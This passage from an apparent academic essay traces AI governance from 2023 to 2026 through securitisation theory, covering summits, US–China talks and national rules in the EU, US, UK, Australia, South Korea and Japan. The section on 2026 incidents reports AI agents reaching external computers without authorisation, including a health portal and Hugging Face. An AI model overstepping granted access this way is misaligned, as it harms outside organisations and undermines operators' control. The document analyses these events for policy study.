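They also doubt that the concept of security can simply move from the nation to the planet. Wæver's model came from a world of sovereign states with enemies and emergency powers, and applying it to the planet might bring along the habits of that world. A planetary emergency has no obvious end, and if the threat includes anything that might one day make catastrophe possible, the measures against it have no obvious limit either. Their example is the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of Nick Bostrom, who considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a sufficiently destructive technology.

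This argument is mostly about what states should do, but it also helps to explain what they did. Soviet diplomats thought, with some reason, that an atomic authority with a pro-American majority and no veto would serve American power. Governments that reject an offer to protect humanity may accept that the danger is real but distrust whoever would be in charge. Sears emphasised a different failure, and more warnings about the danger would not fix this one. However, Hobson and Corry don't say how else governments should deal with a danger that really does threaten them all, and leaving it to existing national security agencies also gives power to strong states.

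### Four AI summits

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China and the United States both signed it, but at the next two summits they did not sign the same declaration.

| Summit | United States | China | What the text emphasised |
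|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Risks of frontier models, including catastrophic ones |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Severe risks, such as help with weapons and models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Access, sustainability and inclusion |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Economic development and wider access to AI |

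None of these texts was binding. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement, for reasons that are unclear. In Paris, Britain and the United States both refused to sign, but for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Since the Paris text said little about catastrophe, we cannot infer from the refusals whether either government believed in the danger.

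At the Delhi summit, the United States and China again signed a common document, but it required little and its focus had shifted away from catastrophic risk. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI. The two governments agreed most easily when the text either left out the danger or required no action on it, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of consensus.

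About two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its chip controls against China. The controls were expensive for companies in both countries, whereas the summit's general statement about harm required very little of either government. The controls are therefore better evidence of which account of AI guided policy, and they point to national securitisation. This makes Bletchley weak evidence against Sears, although it might look like a case in which great powers agreed on a threat to humanity and then failed to act.

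### The US–China dialogue

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the plan on national security grounds, because the talks could show Washington what progress China was making and where it was vulnerable. This defence fits Lewis-Jones's argument about nuclear weapons that states will protect humanity only if they can present it as protecting themselves. It fits less well with the idea that one must choose between Sears's two accounts.

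The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main dangers, and Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he named runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Neither is a rival state, so he was describing a shared threat. But he did so through an institution set up to negotiate tariffs, which is a routine diplomatic channel and far from an extraordinary measure.

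At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi approved a channel for reporting AI incidents and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. The name was Trump's. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

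Trump ruled out anything more ambitious almost at once. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share technology "because we're leading by a lot". He put the lead at a year or more. His reason was the distribution of power, which is Sears's first variable, and it resembles Truman's reason for keeping the bomb. Three days after the summit ended, a Chinese spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A government that is behind has less to lose from common rules, and China would have more allies in the UN than in bilateral talks.

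In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

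Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their main result on AI came out the next day, when Bessent said in an interview that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

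Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The new understanding covers more operations than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is also fairly easy to make, because few generals want to give up command to a machine.

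It is unclear whether the promised second session of the dialogue took place, so it can't yet count as evidence of joint action or of failure. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the session as due that month and suggested that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

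Sears's three great powers did act together on another subject. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen that month, and TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model* reports that they produced a declaration on peace. It covered subjects including nuclear risk reduction and UN reform, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not list AI among them. The Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, said that Washington wanted strategic stability but still insisted on a favourable regional balance of power. The US and Chinese armed forces also held talks in November on avoiding accidents and communicating in a crisis.

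### What would count against Sears?

AI diplomacy since 2023 broadly fits the theory. The distribution of power is unsettled, companies and defence officials who benefit from competition have a lot of influence in Washington, and Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good". Under those conditions Sears would expect talk but no joint restraint, and that is what has happened. However, an explanation based only on the American lead would predict the same thing, so this fit doesn't show that securitisation adds anything.

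Two results would be more informative. If the United States and China accepted binding limits on training advanced models while each still called the other its main threat and the race was close, then national securitisation would not have had the effect Sears attributed to it. If instead both governments treated AI as a threat to humanity in their internal assessments and trusted each other reasonably well, yet still did nothing, the theory would have left out something important, perhaps lock-in. A defender could explain away this second result slightly more easily, because Sears only said that a shared concern for humanity *can* open the way to agreement.

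In both cases, researchers would have to measure consensus before looking at what the governments did, or the test would be circular.

Rival powers have acted jointly before, in cases where they had to give up little. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but went on testing underground. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were among the countries that agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for which industry was already developing substitutes. The ozone treaty doesn't contradict Sears's theory, which is about extraordinary measures, because governments negotiated it much like any other environmental agreement. But it shows that rivals can deal with a danger to everyone without first securitising it, provided the sacrifice is small enough.

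The AI agreements of 2026 fit this pattern. An incident hotline and a promise to keep people in charge of major military operations involve little sacrifice for either side, and neither slows the development of AI. An agreement to hold back a model that one country's companies were ready to sell would be much better evidence that concern for humanity had changed what the great powers were willing to do.

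## What changed policy while the warnings continued?

The United States differs from China and the EU in dozens of ways that could explain their AI policies. Comparing a government with its own past removes many of these differences. The American constitution, the EU treaties and the powers of a British prime minister were much the same in 2026 as in 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why policy changed in between. Warnings of catastrophe also continued throughout those years, although some governments stopped repeating them. The most likely causes of change are new governments, companies with money at stake, and events that showed what AI systems could do.

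### A new president

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its reporting duty covered the largest models and, at a threshold a thousand times lower (10^23 calculations), models trained mainly on biological data. It directed agencies to draft standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train powerful models. Much of the rest dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models with their developers' agreement. No developer needed permission to train or release a model. The order was very broad and parts of it were binding, but it stayed close to ordinary regulation apart from its use of a wartime production law.

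The Republicans had decided to repeal the order before Donald Trump won the election. In their July 2024 platform, they called it "dangerous" and complained that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". They did not argue that advanced AI was safe and hardly discussed the question, so it would be a stretch to say they had examined the warning and rejected it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, was mostly about building faster. But under the plan, the renamed centre would also test advanced models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

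Federal policy therefore put much less emphasis on AI as an existential threat, but it still relied on national-security arguments. Outside the government, the warnings had not weakened. In October 2025 thousands of people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

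This is good evidence that a new government can change policy while the warnings stay the same. The legal institutions were the same and the United States still led in AI, so the main difference was who held office. But economic interests played some part in who won. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing Biden's AI policy as one reason. It is hard to say how much such supporters influenced the platform, since many Republicans would have disliked the order anyway.

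Trump had much less success against the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Nearly every Republican senator voted to remove it, so party can't explain the result. Senators who spoke against the provision worried mainly about children, artists and states' rights, and said little about extinction.

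An attempt to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill also failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Trump didn't have the agreement he needed from Congress or the courts to override one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

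### Britain's missing bill

Britain also changed governments, but the new government did not change policy in the way it had promised. In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that his government would not rush to regulate it. Few heads of government have used existential framing so openly, yet Sunak proposed no binding law. His main measure was the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models if their developers allow it and has no power to stop a release.

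Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won the election, but July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, committed ministers only to "seek to establish" suitable rules. More than two years later there was still no bill. The government did not list one in its AI update of 7 September 2026, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

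In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suggests that the nation had replaced humanity as the referent object, but the institute's research changed less. In July 2025 it and several partners launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Ministers used existential framing less in their speeches, while the government's own scientists largely kept it.

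Ministers may have held back the British bill because they wanted AI to revive a slow economy. They had published a plan for this in January 2025. *The Guardian* reported that February that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. If the newspaper was right, the American change of government affected the bill more than any other. The two explanations are compatible, and we would need cabinet papers to weigh them.

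### Bargaining over foundation models

In the EU, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding rules for the most capable models a few weeks before the AI Act was agreed. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 to put legal duties on developers of *foundation models*, large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Negotiators for the member states had been moving towards a compromise that put the heaviest duties on developers of the most powerful models. On 10 November, officials from the three countries rejected this approach, and the talks broke down.

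The three governments then circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish "model cards" that described what a model could do and how they had tested it. At first nobody would face a penalty for breaking a code. The governments argued that the danger came from how people used AI, so the law should regulate those uses and not the underlying technology.

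France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, in Paris, was seven months old and was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, the French digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, announced that month that it had raised about $500 million, with backing from German companies including SAP and Bosch. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued for regulating products rather than models, which was close to the three governments' position.

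American companies had wanted something similar. In June 2023 *TIME* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before, in which the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. These records show who could get a meeting, but not whether the meetings changed any official's opinion. Officials writing a law for an industry would have to talk to it in any case.

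The dates are better evidence. France, Germany and Italy all signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Less than three weeks later, they were asking the EU not to set enforceable rules for those models. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so it doesn't prove that they believed the warning, but all three are unlikely to have become more sceptical in that time. Existential framing was then near its height in Europe. President Macron also openly gave an economic reason, complaining three days after the final deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer made.

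Italy fits this explanation less well, because it had no company like Mistral. Its industry minister had met his French and German counterparts in Rome on 30 October to discuss cooperation on AI, and he may have been supporting a joint industrial policy.

Another event that month helped the other side. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and he was back within five days. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the drama showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. The dismissal had nothing to do with European law and nobody was hurt, but Benifei could use it because it seemed to support an argument he already had.

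Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. The additional duties on systemic risk apply only above the Act's computing threshold. At the time, GPT-4 probably exceeded it, but no European model was known to. France, Germany and Italy failed to remove binding duties, but they secured a code of practice as a way to comply and a threshold that, for the moment, spared their companies the additional duties.

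Economic interests explain these concessions well, but not why any binding duties survived when the EU's three largest economies opposed them. The duties survived because members of the European Parliament wanted them and the treaties required Parliament's consent. It also helped that refusing a deal would have put the whole Act at risk shortly before the 2024 European elections.

### The Omnibus

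Companies had more success with the Act's rules for high-risk uses. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission's spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed pausing the rules for high-risk uses, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

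The resulting regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applicants, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys.

There was a practical reason for the delay, although it also looks like a clear victory for lobbying. The European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show they complied, and companies could hardly prepare for inspections without knowing what would be checked. The executives had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice, but legislators did not change the start date of those duties. This fits the standards explanation slightly better than the lobbying one, though the missing standards also gave the lobbyists a very good argument.

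Existential framing grew during this period. The scientists in London and the Five Eyes agencies both issued urgent warnings between the Commission's proposal and the final text. However, the EU mainly postponed protections against unfair or faulty decisions about ordinary people. Someone who feared extinction might not have objected to that delay, because the duties on systemic risk were the rules that closely matched those fears.

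From 2 December 2026, the same regulation also bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Legislators added the ban after a scandal at the start of the year, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The scandal led to a stricter rule within months, in a law meant mainly to ease requirements on companies.

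### What makes an event matter?

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how disasters affect policy. Birkland defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or group of people. Officials and the public learn of the event at roughly the same time, so those who prefer the existing policy have little chance to prepare a reassuring account.

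On Birkland's account, an event's effect on policy depends heavily on who is ready to explain it and whether they have a proposal. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups used pictures of oily birds to press for a law that Congress had been arguing about for years, and it passed in 1990. Hurricanes often caused far more damage, but no comparable movement demanded prevention, so Congress mostly talked about relief for the victims.

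In securitisation theory, such people make a securitising move, and the event is one of the facilitating conditions. Birkland's approach starts instead with the event, which is a material fact, and asks who took it up. An analyst who follows him is less likely to credit a speaker with a change that would have happened anyway.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached external computers without authorisation in several incidents. In June an OpenAI model in training got into a section holding private files on an Australian health statistics portal, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In July agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached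 three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models |
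| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an investigation of AI developers |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing |
| 5 November | The US Justice Department sets up its own task force |
| 10 November | Australia announces binding rules and a regulator |
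| 3 December | The White House and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord |

The companies reacted first, and they needed little outside help to understand what had happened because their engineers could read the agents' logs. Of these episodes, this comes closest to an event that caused a response on its own, although fear of lawsuits and stricter laws may have contributed. The pauses were also temporary and voluntary, so they count as policy outcomes only in a loose sense.

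The incidents don't explain everything that followed, because some of it had started earlier. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation had been confirmed, and Axios reported that the agency had begun it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure can't have triggered the investigation.

The EU had less need for a new response. The AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and it allows the European Commission to request documents and information from them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine them. It could therefore act on the incidents by writing to the developers, without a new law or a securitising move.

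### Australia before and after the breach

Australia is the best case for judging what an incident can add to policy, because its government announced its plans in some detail shortly before it heard about the breach. In 2025 the government dropped a plan for an AI Act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to put national AI standards into law.

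Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* (2026) describes a speech by Albanese that was mostly about data centres, artists' rights and jobs. He wanted large new data centres to pay for their own power supply, and promised strong copyright protection for writers and musicians. An Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, and a bill would reach parliament in early 2027. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) likewise lists the speech's subjects as copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Albanese did use some security language, warning against leaving "our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". But the threat there was dependence on foreign companies, and his remedies were ordinary economic regulation.

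OpenAI's agent had got into the portal the month before, but the company told nobody in the Australian government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff check once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry in Canberra. The incident could not affect the July speech because the speechwriters did not know about it. An incident can become a focusing event only if someone reports it, and Australia had no law requiring AI developers to do so.

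On 10 November Albanese announced very different plans. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, let outsiders evaluate their models, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties and be able to impose large fines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach.

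The incident can't explain why Australia decided to legislate, but it is the most plausible explanation for why safety became such a large part of the legislation. Laws elsewhere may have helped. Several of the Australian duties resemble those in California's SB 53, which gave officials a list to use when they suddenly needed one. This is close to Kingdon's account, in which specialists have a proposal ready before a policy window opens.

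None of it is law yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government has published no draft bill, no start date and no threshold for which models it will cover. The review recommended only that officials *consider* mandatory incident reporting, which is weaker than what the ministers announced.

### One breach, several lessons

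The June breach caused little harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Albanese calling its direct implications "minor", though he added that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. In Birkland's terms, the breach mattered as a sign that greater harm was possible, and people had to interpret it that way.

The three ministers gave different accounts of the problem. At the press conference on 10 November, Albanese blamed the company and called its conduct "completely unacceptable". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, thought the main lesson was that Australia had to work closely with the companies that build advanced AI. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, was more worried by how quickly AI finds weaknesses in software. By his figures, which Stanciuc also reports, the time needed to exploit a flaw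 had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Albanese's account could easily have led to a fine, Marles's to a partnership, and Burke's to a programme to repair government computers, but all three supported the same package.

Burke also wanted to update the criminal law so that nobody could claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun makes the developer responsible for what its system does. This matches one of the review's suggestions, a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Someone who saw the agent as a faulty product might have proposed a recall instead.

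Parliament had set up its AI committee in August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, so a committee already existed that could hold a hearing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before it on 6 October. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon apologised and described new internal controls. Altman stayed away. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, presents his absence as a way of avoiding some of the publicity.

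Six days later the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to require companies training new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them. It also asked for a review of copyright, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Copyright had nothing to do with the breach, so members evidently had the proposal already and saw a good moment to press it, much as Benifei did with Altman's dismissal in 2023.

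Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The breach had made such a rule harder to oppose, because the company had just apologised, so this statement is weak evidence that the breach changed the company's view. Chip companies faced a similar problem in Washington that November, when a scandal weakened their best-known spokesman.

Officials did use the language of threat. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reports that in late October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, called AI an "unprecedented" threat, referring to foreign governments that use AI to attack computer networks. But in the June breach a company lost track of its own system, and no foreign government was behind it. Albanese talked instead about public trust, saying "social licence is absolutely critical".

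Neither of them presented AI as a danger to human survival. Scientists had increasingly framed AI as an existential threat, but there is little sign that the Australian government had done the same. It still moved from economic rules to binding duties on the most advanced models in four months. If those duties pass, they will be a case of strict AI regulation without successful macrosecuritisation. A defender of the theory could argue that earlier warnings had prepared ministers to see a small breach as a sign of worse to come. That is possible, and interviews with the people who drafted the rules might settle it.

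### The American response

The United States had at least as much reason to act. OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites, Hugging Face is based in New York, and all the developers concerned were American. The main US response was the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was then considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

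By 3 December the accord was still voluntary, but it had become more specific. At a meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as wanting these controls to keep models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", which almost certainly refers to the incidents.

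American and Australian officials therefore drew a partly similar lesson, that developers need better control of their agents and outside checks. They differed on enforcement. An Australian regulator could fine a company that refused an evaluation, while a company that ignored the American accord would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. They differ less on coverage, since both responses are aimed at the leading developers. Neither response departs far from ordinary regulation. The American commitments may well take effect first, because Australia's bill is not due in parliament until 2027.

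Material interests explain much of the difference in enforcement. The developers are American companies in a race that Trump says the United States is winning, and he had ruled out "putting on brakes" a few days before the accord. Australia has no frontier developer, so strict rules would mainly burden foreign companies. But its interests are mixed, because OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney and Albanese has said he wants more investment of this kind. He presumably judged that the companies needed Australia's land, energy and customers enough to accept the rules.

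Institutional differences favour the same outcome, so the two influences are hard to separate. An Australian prime minister normally leads a majority in the lower house and can expect it to pass most of his bills, though he may have to bargain in the Senate. A US president can announce an accord on his own but needs Congress to pass a statute. Trump did not ask Congress to make the accord binding when he signed it, although he could have, which suggests that procedure was not the only obstacle.

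Britain is a useful check on both explanations. It has a parliamentary system like Australia's, and its governing party has a large majority and had promised binding rules. By September 2026 the government had still not produced a bill. One difference is that no developer had disclosed a breach of a British government website. Another is that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so strict rules would affect a large domestic employer. If a similar breach in Britain led ministers to introduce the bill they had been putting off, that would strengthen the case that the breach in Australia was what changed policy there.

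The agencies that Trump set up afterwards also show that an event can do little to determine how it is interpreted. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton runs the intelligence agencies and the FTC chairman protects consumers, so the choice of leaders did not settle whether AI was a security problem. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among the groups the force would consult.

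The Justice Department's task force was less ambiguous. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes its purpose as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. But in that summer's incidents, the companies' own agents had gone where nobody had authorised them to go. The department may have been responding to other dangers, but if it meant to respond to the incidents, it had treated a technical failure as a threat from an enemy, which prosecutors know how to handle.

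Existential framing in the White House was still weak, even though "superintelligence", a word that people who warn of extinction often use, had suddenly appeared in official documents and in the name of these bodies. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, and according to Engadget he has talked of banning the old name. Counting uses of the word could therefore overstate how common existential framing was. At the December meeting, officials and companies played down one danger, repeating the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

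The attention that followed the incidents may not last. Birkland found that events make change easier for a short period, and Australia's bill is not expected until early 2027, months after the breach became public. By then OpenAI and the other developers will have had time to study the proposals and lobby against the expensive parts. If the final law keeps independent evaluations and large fines without another incident, the breach will have had a more lasting effect than most focusing events.

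## Do framing, institutions or material conditions best predict the rules adopted?

Each kind of explanation fits some governments well. Product law helps explain the EU's AI Act, control of the chip supply helps explain American export controls, and a breach by an AI agent helps explain Australia's plans. But if we can pick a different explanation for each country, we will always find one that fits. A fairer test is to ask the same questions about several governments: the EU, the US federal government, California, New York, the UK, China, South Korea and Japan, as they stood in early December 2026. The aim is to find what made a government more likely to impose binding rules on frontier developers, whether or not it treated AI as a security matter.

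### Three predictions

If framing drives policy, binding rules should appear where presidents, ministers or leading legislators have said that AI could end or permanently ruin humanity. The rules should cover the dangers in those warnings, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control, and should follow fairly soon after spring 2023, when the warnings became prominent.

If institutions drive policy, governments that already regulated similar products or services should act first, because they only have to extend an existing law. Their rules should cover the harms their regulators already dealt with, even if officials warn about extinction.

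The simplest material prediction is that governments avoid imposing costs on their own companies. Governments without a large frontier AI industry would adopt binding duties, since foreign firms would pay for them, while governments with one would adopt low-cost duties or none. New rules would follow changes in the technology or the market. One could also argue the reverse, that governments regulate an industry because they have one, so the calculations below include both versions.

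### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* reports that the Act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both main parties, despite the turmoil after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law that month. Its stated purposes, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. Seventeen of the articles listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) are about promoting the industry.

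Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to find, assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents and report the results to the science minister. According to ZDNet Korea, this safety duty applies to systems that meet all three conditions: they were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, they use state-of-the-art technology, and they could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower.

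When the act took effect on 22 January 2026, officials believed that no model in the world met these conditions, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, and applies only to companies that ignore an order to correct a problem. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the ministry will put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as deaths. The duty is therefore legally binding but has had little effect so far.

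Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, suggests that the country caught the "AI safety bug" when it hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, and that politicians wanted to be at the forefront. The summit may have sped up legislation, but interest in AI law predated it. Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that members of the previous parliament, whose term ended that month, had introduced 170 bills that mentioned AI.

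The act also borrows from older Korean internet law. Foreign AI companies must appoint a local representative if they pass certain revenue or user thresholds, and OpenAI and Google have passed them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). South Korea had applied very similar thresholds to foreign online services since 2019. This supports the institutional explanation, at least for that part of the act.

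Security arguments became more prominent after the law passed. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes nine bills to amend the act, all introduced between late June and early August 2026. One would let the government designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. In November the presidential AI committee set up a task force on superintelligence but also decided, Kim reports, that rules for companies should mostly clarify existing duties instead of adding new ones.

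### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. The government's separate guidelines for business aren't binding either. *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that a draft revision would ask companies to keep people involved in decisions by AI agents.

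This voluntary approach may be ending. On 11 November 2026, a government working group proposed safety duties for AI above a certain performance level, along with reports to the state and orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the act on 27 November. In the same month, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for better regulation of AI at a summit in France but did not sign its final document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026).

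### Coding the eight governments

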